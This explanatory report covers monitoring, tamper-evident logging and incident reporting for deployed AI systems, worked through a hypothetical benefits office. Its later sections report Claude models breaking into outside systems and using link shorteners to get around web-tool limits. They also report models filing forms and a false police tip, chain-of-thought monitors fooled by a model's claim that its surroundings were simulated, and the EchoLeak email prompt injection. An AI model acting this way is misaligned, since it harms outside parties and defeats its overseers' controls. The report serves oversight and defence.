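Monitoring also needs many scans. Suppose the share of cancers the AI detects falls from 90% to 80%. Detecting that fall takes about 200 cancers in each period, by the same formula as for the benefit claims. If six in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, that means following up about 33,000 people per period. Few hospitals screen that many people in a year, so manufacturers would have to combine results from several hospitals and check that a good average does not hide one hospital where the AI is failing.

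## Checking that monitoring would notice a failure

A month without alerts, like an empty incident log, does not prove that nothing went wrong. Suppose experts at the benefits office check 300 random claims and find nothing wrong. If n random checks find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). For 300 checks that is 1%, or 500 wrong recommendations a month, the number the office's AI actually makes.

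The office can test its monitoring by working out how much of the AI's use it covers, planting faults, measuring how long failures go unnoticed, and comparing what the monitoring found with what other people found.

### Coverage

Suppose the office buys a second AI model to act as a monitor. It reads each recommendation alongside the claimant's documents and sends an alert if it finds a likely serious error. The dashboard shows that the monitor checked 100% of the claims it received. But 10,000 of the month's 50,000 claims arrive on paper and never reach the monitor, and another 4,000 include files it can't open. The monitor has therefore checked only 36,000 claims, or 72%. To discover this, the office has to compare the dashboard's total with a count from elsewhere, such as the number of decision letters it posted.

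The unchecked 28% of claims may contain more than 28% of the errors, because a document that the monitor can't open may also be hard for the AI to read. If those 14,000 claims contain 200 of the 500 errors, the monitor can catch at most 60% of the errors. The office can estimate how many errors the unchecked claims contain by having experts check a random sample of them.

Analysts may not follow up every alert either. If 60% of errors are in claims the monitor checks, if the monitor flags 90% of those errors, and if analysts follow up 80% of its alerts, the office notices only 43% of its errors (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 216 of the 500.

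Monitoring also covers some kinds of failure better than others. A monitor that compares recommendations with documents won't detect that the office sent a correct decision to the wrong address. The office should therefore list the failures it worries about and note which monitor, if any, could detect each one.

### Planted faults

The office can reuse the seeded errors from its test of reviewers, but it should insert them where real claims enter the system and count an error as caught only if the responsible person takes the right action. A test that fed the errors directly to the monitor would miss the problems with paper claims and ignored alerts.

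The thresholds for the overall error rate need a separate drill. The experts normally find about 23 errors in 2,300 checked claims, and if the count reaches 39, the operations manager has to contact the provider the same day. The office could add 20 known errors to one batch, which should raise the count to about 43, and see whether the manager contacts the provider. Someone then has to remove the planted errors from the statistics.

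Real past failures make good test material. In September 2026 Anthropic described testing whether its monitors would have caught incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. The classifier behind auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

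Another set of monitors reads a model's chain of thought afterwards. These would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of its actions can repeat the model's mistake.

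As with Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, a monitor's designers may have built it to recognise the failures used in the test. The office could keep some past failures secret from the designers and ask someone else to invent variations.

### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

As with the agent's 10,000 commands, most alerts can be false even if the monitor is accurate. The share of alerts that are genuine is

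r × c ÷ [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

where r is the share of outputs with the fault, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Suppose the benefits office's monitor can read every claim, catches 90% of faulty recommendations and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The table shows how its alerts change as the fault becomes rarer.

| Faulty recommendations among 50,000 | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
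|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 495 | 48% |
| 50 | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 500 | 1% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, analysts who spend five minutes on each alert work about 42 hours a month to find four or five faults. If they start closing alerts unread, the office misses faults that the monitor flagged. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) expect sensitivity and the burden of alerts to become harder to balance as AI systems grow.

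For half of the alerts in the last row to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 sound recommendations. The office could lower the rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then catch fewer faults. A simple rule works better for some failures. For example, software can check whether a letter contains another claimant's reference number by comparing the numbers exactly, and it will rarely be wrong.

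A monitor can be good even if few of its alerts are genuine. If the fault could expose someone's medical records, 100 false alerts for each genuine one may be acceptable. And a monitor whose alerts are nearly all genuine may be flagging only the most obvious cases.

### Detection delay

The longer a continuing fault goes undetected, the more people it harms. Suppose a software update makes the AI misread one kind of pension letter, which leads to 20 wrong decisions a month, and the office relies on experts who check a random 500 of its 50,000 claims each month. The chance that a month's sample includes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. On average, the first case will take about five and a half months to appear, by which time the fault will have affected about 110 claimants. Even then, the experts may take it for an isolated error.

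The office can do that calculation before anything goes wrong. Measuring how long real failures went unnoticed is harder, because the office has to establish when each one began and can't include those it hasn't yet found. Suppose that monitoring finds six failures in spring, each within a week of its start. In September, the office learns from successful appeals that two more began in spring. In June it could have reported that it noticed every known failure within a week, although two of the eight took months to notice.

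A report is more useful if it gives the longest delay alongside the median, separates the failures that monitoring found from those that other people found, and revises old figures when new cases come to light. It also helps to split each delay into the time before the first alert and the time from that alert until someone understood it, because checking more claims would not have solved the problem if an alert waited three weeks in a queue.

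### Failures that other people find

Whenever a claimant, a reviewer or another office reports a failure, the benefits office should check whether its monitoring had already flagged it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, unless the people affected report them. They also find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely track them. The errors that the benefits office's reviewers correct are near misses, and the office could compare them with the monitor's alerts.

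The largest set of figures on who notices failures comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It covers hundreds of thousands of resolved or mitigated incidents that involved a generative AI service, such as Azure OpenAI, or had a related term such as "GPT" in the title. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. In a comparison set of the same size from other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

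Chen and colleagues give two main explanations. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The generative AI services' monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services.

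The true share of AI failures that Microsoft's monitors missed was probably higher than 38.3%, because the database contains only failures that somebody or something noticed. Most of the incidents were unlike a wrong benefit decision. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, 35.7% failed deployments, and only 14.5% invalid outputs or faulty content filters. Users often had to report invalid outputs and faulty filters themselves, so an office worried about wrong decisions should expect to depend on people even more than Microsoft did. However, the data come from one company and end in early 2024, so they are poor evidence about monitors in use today.

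The study also reports that 11.0% of the incidents raised by monitors of generative AI services turned out to be false, compared with 3.8% for other services. It calls this the "false alarm rate", which differs from the share of acceptable outputs that a monitor wrongly flags. Both rates are far lower than the shares of false alerts in the benefits example, probably because many of Microsoft's monitors check for common, measurable problems. One raises an alert if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour.

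### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Two incomplete lists of failures can give an estimate of how many are on neither. Suppose that over several months the office's monitors find 40 failures and complaints reveal 30, with 10 on both lists. The monitors found a third of the failures that complaints revealed. If they also found a third of all failures, there were 120 in total. The two lists together contain 60 different failures, so another 60 went unseen.

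Ecologists use this method, called capture and recapture, to count wild animals. The general formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of failures on both. The estimate is rough when m is small. With the usual correction for small numbers, the office's total falls to about 115, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 70 to 160.

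The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. In practice, some failures are obvious to everyone while others go unnoticed, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The same happens if analysts adjust the monitors after reading complaints. If 20 failures had been on both lists instead of 10, the estimate would have been only 60.

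The estimate can also be too high. If monitors find failures and the office corrects them before any letter goes out, the claimants have nothing to complain about, so fewer failures appear on both lists. With only five on both lists, the estimate would be 240. Clerks who fail to recognise that an alert and a complaint concern the same case would also reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate.

Wrong grants are a particular problem because they rarely lead to complaints. Suppose the monitors' 40 failures are 20 wrong refusals and 20 wrong grants, while all 30 complaints concern refusals. The formula then gives an estimate of 20 × 30 ÷ 10, or 60, wrong refusals, of which the monitors found a third. The complaints provide no information about the number of wrong grants, so the total of 120 is right only if the monitors also found a third of those. If they found a tenth, there are 200 wrong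 grants and 260 failures altogether.

In most offices the estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, unless staff routinely fix problems before claimants see them. It is still useful, because a manager who knows of 60 failures may otherwise assume there are no more.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly searched its records of what Claude had done during tests and other internal use. It published the first results on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

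The scan did not cover all the transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search to save time, and it discovered the gap in August because it was preparing files for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, to examine. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again and found no others of similar or greater severity. The company published this result on 9 September.

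A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

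The company found these cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian-language report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Some of the behaviour had happened more than once. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

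The best-documented case is a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

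Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October according to press accounts, or 8 October according to its own. The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Both organisations had a record of the tip for those 72 days without noticing it. The spam filter may have prevented a wasted investigation, but it also removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would notice the failure.

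### What Anthropic changed

In late August, before the October report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An alarm for unexpected internet access would probably not have stopped the police tip, because Anthropic had deliberately sent that model to real websites.

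In October the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". According to Bot Mutiny, it also moved some evaluations offline, stopped others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Fortune adds that the company was changing how it trains its models. Switching off access is the strongest short-term measure of these because it prevents the harm even if the monitoring fails.

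Anthropic also built new tools that blocked all the reported cases in a test. This is fairly weak evidence because the designers already knew about those failures. A stronger test would include unfamiliar cases and harmless actions. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

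### What a search of past records can establish

A search of old records can establish that a failure happened, when it began and how many similar cases the search found. Nobody outside Anthropic had complained about the police tip, for example, so without a transcript it might never have been discovered.

A search that finds nothing proves much less. The September search found no further incidents as severe as the four break-ins, yet Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after publishing that result. The findings are compatible because a false tip is less severe than breaking into a company's systems. But anyone who took the September result to mean that Claude had caused no other trouble would have been wrong.

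The September search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

Checking a sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag would provide only limited evidence that it had missed few incidents. If people read a random 3,000 and found no incidents, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000, so there could still be up to about 472,000 incidents. They would have to read about 140 million transcripts, again finding none, to show that the scan had missed no more than ten.

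A more practical check would be to plant known failures in the archive. Anthropic could add transcripts of many kinds of failure, including dull ones such as a model submitting a form it should not have, and count how many the first scan passes on and how many of those the second stage recognises. This would give a catch rate for each kind of planted failure, but it would not cover actions that the company never recorded.

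## Keeping logs that allow an incident to be reconstructed

An event log helps after an incident only if it already contains what the investigator needs, because by then the reviewer may have forgotten the case and the provider may have replaced the model. The office should therefore first list the questions an investigator will ask, then choose log fields that answer them.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in the task itself, such as overlooking a document. The user's request and the documents the agent retrieved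 mainly help identify contextual factors, and a record of changes to the system helps identify system factors. The agent's outputs, actions and written reasoning can help identify all three, although the reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

### A wrongly refused claim

On 7 October the benefits office refuses claim 48213, and the claimant appeals. The right-hand column is a complete log entry for that decision.

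| Investigator's question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which case is this? | Identifiers | Entry 730,112; claim 48213 |
| What did the AI receive? | Input | Application form and a 40-page file, kept as stored copy 9917 |
| Which system handled it? | Model version and configuration | Model 4.2, instructions version 17, reads the first 30 pages of a file |
| What could it do? | Permissions | Read claim files and the wage register, but not send letters |
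| What else did it consult? | Tools called | Wage register at 10:14:05; reply: employed, €1,900 a month, last updated 31 August |
| What did it produce? | Output | Refusal recommended at 10:14:09 because earnings exceed the limit |
| What could the reviewer see? | Reviewer's view | The AI's summary and pages 1 to 30 of the file |
| What did the reviewer decide, and when? | Decision | Reviewer 7 opened the file at 10:52:10 and confirmed the refusal at 10:52:41 |
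| What happened next? | Effect | Refusal letter sent at 16:00 |

Page 31 of the file is a letter from a former employer showing that the claimant's job ended on 15 September. The AI received only the first 30 pages, so it did not read the letter. The wage register was five weeks out of date and still listed the job. The reviewer spent 31 seconds on a claim that needs about three minutes, but the reviewers' screen also stops at page 30, so a slower review would probably have missed the letter too. The office should raise both page limits, show reviewers the date of the register entry and reopen other claims with long files.

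If the log doesn't record the version and configuration, the investigator can't find out whether the AI received the letter, because in October the office was moving from model 4.1, which reads whole files, to model 4.2 and ran both side by side. If the AI did receive the letter, the provider has to find out why the model didn't use it. Otherwise, the office only has to change a setting. The office also can't tell which other claims are at risk. If 2,000 of October's claims had more than 30 pages and model 4.2 handled half of them, the office has to recheck all 2,000, whereas a complete log would narrow the search to 1,000.

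If the log instead omits what the reviewer saw, it shows only that someone took 31 seconds to confirm a refusal that a letter in the file contradicted. The office would probably blame the reviewer. It could not tell whether the letter was missing from the screen or the reviewer overlooked it, so it would not know which problem to fix. The office can record the version of the screen layout and the pages loaded, then rebuild the view later without having saved a picture of every screen.

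Outsiders face the same difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues, who use EchoLeak as a case study, could not determine from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's requests or recognized the difference and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

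An investigator may also want to run the claim again. This requires the exact model version and settings, including the random seed and the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. The provider must also keep the old model available, so the office should require this in the contract.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A manager who is embarrassed by the 31 seconds might change them to 310. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short code that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data, and the same data always gives the same code. The chain works as follows:

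1. The software joins the first event to a fixed starting value and calculates a hash.
2. It joins that hash to the second event, calculates a new hash and stores it with the second event.
3. It repeats this for every later event, so each hash depends on all the events before it.
4. To check the log, someone recalculates the hashes from the beginning and looks for the first one that differs from the stored value.

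Each new hash is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, eᵢ is the new event, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function.

In a simple example of this effect, each event is a number, and each hash is the last two digits of seven times the previous hash plus the event. The second event is 31, the reviewer's time in seconds.

| Event | Original calculation | Original hash | After changing 31 to 310 | New hash |
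|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 31 | 7 × 12 + 31 = 115 | 15 | 7 × 12 + 310 = 394 | 94 |
| 45 | 7 × 15 + 45 = 150 | 50 | 7 × 94 + 45 = 703 | 03 |

If the manager changes only the event, the stored hash of 15 no longer matches it. If the manager also replaces 15 with 94, the next hash no longer matches. This toy calculation is too weak for real use, because changing 31 to 131 would leave the hash at 15. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second event that gives the same hash with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

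Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash after the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, points out that only a hash stored elsewhere can expose such a rewrite. If an outside auditor already holds the original final hash of 50, the manager's new value of 03 reveals the change. The office could send the auditor its latest hash every hour, but someone could still rewrite entries added since the last hash was sent without being noticed.

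### What a hash chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the software records that the reviewer saw 40 pages when the screen showed 30, the chain will preserve the mistake. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about hashes that an organisation stores with an outside service. These hashes can prove that a record existed and has not changed, but not who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the content is correct.

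An intact chain also does not prove that the log is complete. If the software never records an event, the remaining entries still fit together. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, states that completeness is not one of the log's goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test of a hash-chained log in which an agent's software recorded its own activity. The testers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

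One authentic log entry, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, can therefore prove that the agent broke a rule, but even a large number of intact entries can't prove that it never did.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with several agents, would place independent recorders where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its events, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. The numbering can reveal missing entries only on channels that have a recorder. If a benefits reviewer pastes a claim into a personal chatbot account, no recorder logs it and the sequence shows no gap.

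The office can also compare its log with a count that somebody else keeps. If the postal service charges for 50,000 decision letters in October and the log has 49,940 entries for letters sent, the office has to explain why 60 letters are missing from the log. It could then put 100 test claims through the system and check whether each one is logged. If all 100 are, then by the rule of three the log is probably missing less than about 3% of claims like them.

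### Agents that act across several companies

Suppose the office's agent asks a document-checking company's agent whether an employer's letter is genuine. The company's agent queries a payroll company, gets no answer and reports the letter as suspect, and the office refuses the claim. All three organizations may have complete logs, but an investigator can't easily match the entries, because the payroll company received thousands of queries that day and has no record of which one concerned this claim.

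Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, describe the same problem. Ordinary logs can record every call between systems without showing on whose authority an agent made each call. They propose that identifiers travel with the task from one agent to the next. For the suspect letter, each company would need to record:

- a case identifier, which stays the same at every company
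- an agent identifier, which shows which agent and version acted and which organisation is responsible for it
- a delegation identifier, which shows who passed on the task, with what permissions and until when.

Sharma and Shah also require that an agent never pass on more authority than it received. They propose an architecture but report no test of whether it would help investigators reconstruct more cases.

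Identifiers could help prevent incidents too. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that companies could restrict their services to agents that have identifiers, and that combined logs could help researchers study how a malfunction spreads from one agent to another. But another agent could copy an identifier, so the office can also require a digital signature, which shows that the message's sender held a particular secret key.

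Differences between the companies' clocks can also make events appear out of order. If the document-checking company's clock is 40 seconds slow, its answer may appear to come before the office's question. Recording the request's identifier with each reply avoids this. The contracts should also set a common retention period, because an investigation may have to stop at the first company that has deleted its log.

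### The log guidelines of Sidhu and colleagues

Sidhu and colleagues provide a more general set of guidelines, which draw on laws, international standards and earlier research. To make incidents traceable, they recommend that organisations:

- record inputs, outputs, the model version, its configuration and other relevant data from each run
- keep a complete, time-stamped record of model updates, further training, changes to safety features and tool access, and approvals to deploy
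- preserve user reports, news coverage and research that may help to identify or explain an incident
- document changes to safeguards, procedures and oversight when they happen
- make unauthorised changes to the log detectable, limit access by role and record that access.

Following the first guideline would have preserved the evidence that model 4.2 never received page 31, and following the fourth would have captured an event such as moving six reviewers to the telephone line. But the list doesn't specifically mention what the reviewer saw or decided, and it includes protection against altered entries but no check for missing ones. An office that adopts the list should add both. Sidhu and colleagues did not test whether following the guidelines helps people reconstruct more incidents.

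Under their privacy guidelines, by contrast, organisations should have a lawful basis and stated purpose for collecting personal data, collect only what is strictly necessary, and replace names with codes or use totals where feasible. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data can make an incident harder to trace, but leave organisations to find the balance. This is difficult to do in advance. For example, nobody at the benefits office knew before the appeal that page 31 would matter.

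### Detailed logs and privacy

A full log of benefit claims contains medical letters, bank statements and home addresses. It also shows how quickly each reviewer works, so the office should decide who may use that information and for what.

Logs can also collect passwords. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 102,233 records from 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. They found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records. Only 44 of these were the developer's own messages. In the others, the agent had repeated the text in its messages or put it into commands. Many of the matches may be harmless, but 208 records contained strings very likely to be real access keys.

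The office could keep documents in a separate, encrypted store and put only a code for the claimant and a hash of each document in the main log. Few employees would have access to both. However, a plain hash is not enough to hide simple facts such as a date of birth, because a century has only about 36,500 possible dates and anyone could hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

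Deleting old data doesn't have to break the chain. The *aiAuthZ* design calculates each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the content, not from the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, keeps the entry and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid, so the office could still prove that it refused claim 48213 on 7 October, but it could no longer prove what was on page 31 or reconstruct the case.

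Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period, extending it when an investigation needs more time, and keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work. They report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the provider would store nothing by default. A claimant may take five months to win an appeal, so the benefits office cannot rely on the provider's copy and has to keep its own.

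### Logging duties and standards in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider, and monitoring by the deployer. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum fields: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, the provider has to work out which fields serve the three purposes.

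Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Like the other high-risk duties, neither will apply to benefits systems before December 2027.

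Six months is too short for the benefits office, because the logs for slower appeals could be deleted before anyone had examined them. The office could keep each log until the deadline for an appeal has passed and any appeal has ended. It should also keep its own record of what reviewers saw and decided, because Article 26 covers logs that the AI system generates automatically, which may not include events in the office's separate case software.

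An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to make the general duty more concrete. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. In June 2026 it was still a final draft, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, already dates the standard 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version.

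A companion European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, has been open for comment since 28 May 2026. iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If both standards are published on time, providers will have about six months to apply them before the first high-risk duties begin. Until the logging standard is published, a buyer should ask a supplier which fields its log contains, because the standard the supplier promises to follow may still change.

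### Two recent designs: Soei and Traccia

Soei, by Khan and K S of the chip company Intel, separates an agent's claim that it has finished a task from evidence that the work succeeded. They ran their prototype on 45 sessions from Khan's own work between April and October 2026. They estimate that in 23.4% of the exchanges where the agent edited code, no check followed the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files, and 186 of these (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

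Another finding supports the "effect" field in the benefits log. Of 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 failed or had no recorded result. A log that stored only requests would have listed all 40 as changes.

The prototype's hash-chained log was 20% of the size of the original records, and a laptop could check the whole chain in about a third of a second. When Khan and K S altered one entry in the middle, the check detected it. This shows that the software works, but any correctly built hash chain would pass that test. They did not test for missing events. Soei builds its log from records that the coding tool has already written, so it would probably miss anything the tool left out.

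The log is small and free of passwords partly because it stores no messages, commands or file contents. Without them, it would be unsuitable as the benefits office's only log, since an investigator could see that a reviewer confirmed a refusal but not what the letter on page 31 said. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed. Recording the results is still a proposal, as are identifying exact file versions by their content, supporting other companies' agents and blocking unverified work. The percentages come from one developer using one product, so they are weak evidence about other workplaces.

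In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a platform of the same name from their employer, Algen.AI. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Traccia records model calls, tool use and safety checks, adds hashes of the input and output, and links the records to human reviews and incident reports. It can also label each record with the article of the EU AI Act it is meant to support, and export a package of evidence protected by a hash.

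There is much less evidence for Traccia than for Soei. Naik and colleagues demonstrate it on one invented loan application and compare its features with those of eight other platforms. They don't measure how many events it misses, whether it detects tampering or whether an investigator can reconstruct a failure from its records. A label that links a record to Article 14 doesn't show that human oversight worked. The platform mostly observes and raises alerts, and Naik and colleagues plan to add broader powers to block an agent's actions.

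Traccia's example record of a human review contains the decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments, but not what was on the reviewer's screen. Traccia deletes the detailed records of each run after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan, but it stores reviews separately. It could therefore still have a record of an approval after deleting the evidence of what the reviewer approved.

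Before buying either design, the benefits office could test it on 20 past errors whose causes are already known. It could run the affected claims through the product and give the resulting records to an investigator who has not seen the cases. The number of causes the investigator identifies correctly would be better evidence than a list of features.

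## Deciding what is an incident and reporting it

The benefits office can tell from the log why it wrongly refused claim 48213, but it still has to find out how many other people the fault harmed and decide whom to tell. The claimant went without money because the AI never received page 31 of the file, and most people would call that an incident. Many legal definitions are narrower, and under some of them the office would have nothing to report.

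### From the first signal to the correction

The claimant's appeal arrives on 2 November with a copy of the former employer's letter. A clerk notices that the letter was already in the file when the office refused the claim, which suggests a fault that could affect other claims. The clerk needs to know where to report this. If the only form is for reversing a refusal, the office will pay this claimant but won't look for other affected claims.

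The next step is triage, which means separating real incidents from false alarms and deciding which to deal with first. The duty manager asks whether the AI was involved, whether the fault is still active and whether anyone is in danger now. The log entry shows that model 4.2 reads only 30 pages, so it will go on missing documents. That afternoon the manager holds back every refusal based on a file of more than 30 pages until someone has read all of it. Nobody has confirmed the cause yet, but a few days' delay does little harm to claimants who would otherwise be refused.

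Severity depends on how many people the fault affected, how badly it affected them and whether the office can undo the damage. Six experts spend about four days rechecking the 1,000 long claims that model 4.2 handled in October and find 30 wrong refusals. Back pay will make up for most of the harm, but two claimants are behind with their rent and could lose their homes, so the office calls them first.

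The office should define its severity levels in advance, because a manager who defined them after a fault could choose a level that avoids an awkward report. It might decide that any fault affecting at least 20 people goes straight to the head of the office. Sidhu and colleagues find that there is no standard classification for AI incidents, so another office might rate the same fault differently. They also list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. In this case the same page limit caused all 30 refusals, so the office records one incident with 30 people affected and gives both numbers in its reports.

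Once the investigators have confirmed the cause, the office has to give the 30 claimants a new decision, their money and an explanation. It also has to tell the provider the model version and the page setting so that the provider can warn its other customers. If the incident is "serious" in the legal sense, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

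Raising the page limit takes minutes, but the office should first save the old configuration and speak to the provider. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the AI in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The office can hold back letters straight away to protect claimants, because doing so doesn't alter the AI. After the limit is raised, the office should rerun the 30 claims to check whether the recommendations are now right. The incident stays open until the office has paid all 30 people.

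### Six definitions and one event

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a definition of an AI incident that governments can adopt, and anyone can submit a report to the public AI Incident Database. Neither imposes a legal duty to report. The EU's AI Act does require incident reporting, for high-risk systems under Article 73 and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most powerful ones, under Article 55. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require it from developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power.

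Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The table applies each definition to the 30 wrong refusals.

| Source | What counts | Near misses | Deadline | The 30 wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | No | None | Probably count |
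| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Yes | None | Count |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Arguable |
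| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same kinds of harm from a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No, on the Act's wording | "Without undue delay" | Almost certainly don't count |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Only some cases of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Don't count |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Don't count |

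If reviewers had read page 31 and stopped all 30 refusals, only the AI Incident Database would have accepted a report. The other five definitions would have excluded the event, even though the AI had the same fault and another office might not have caught it.

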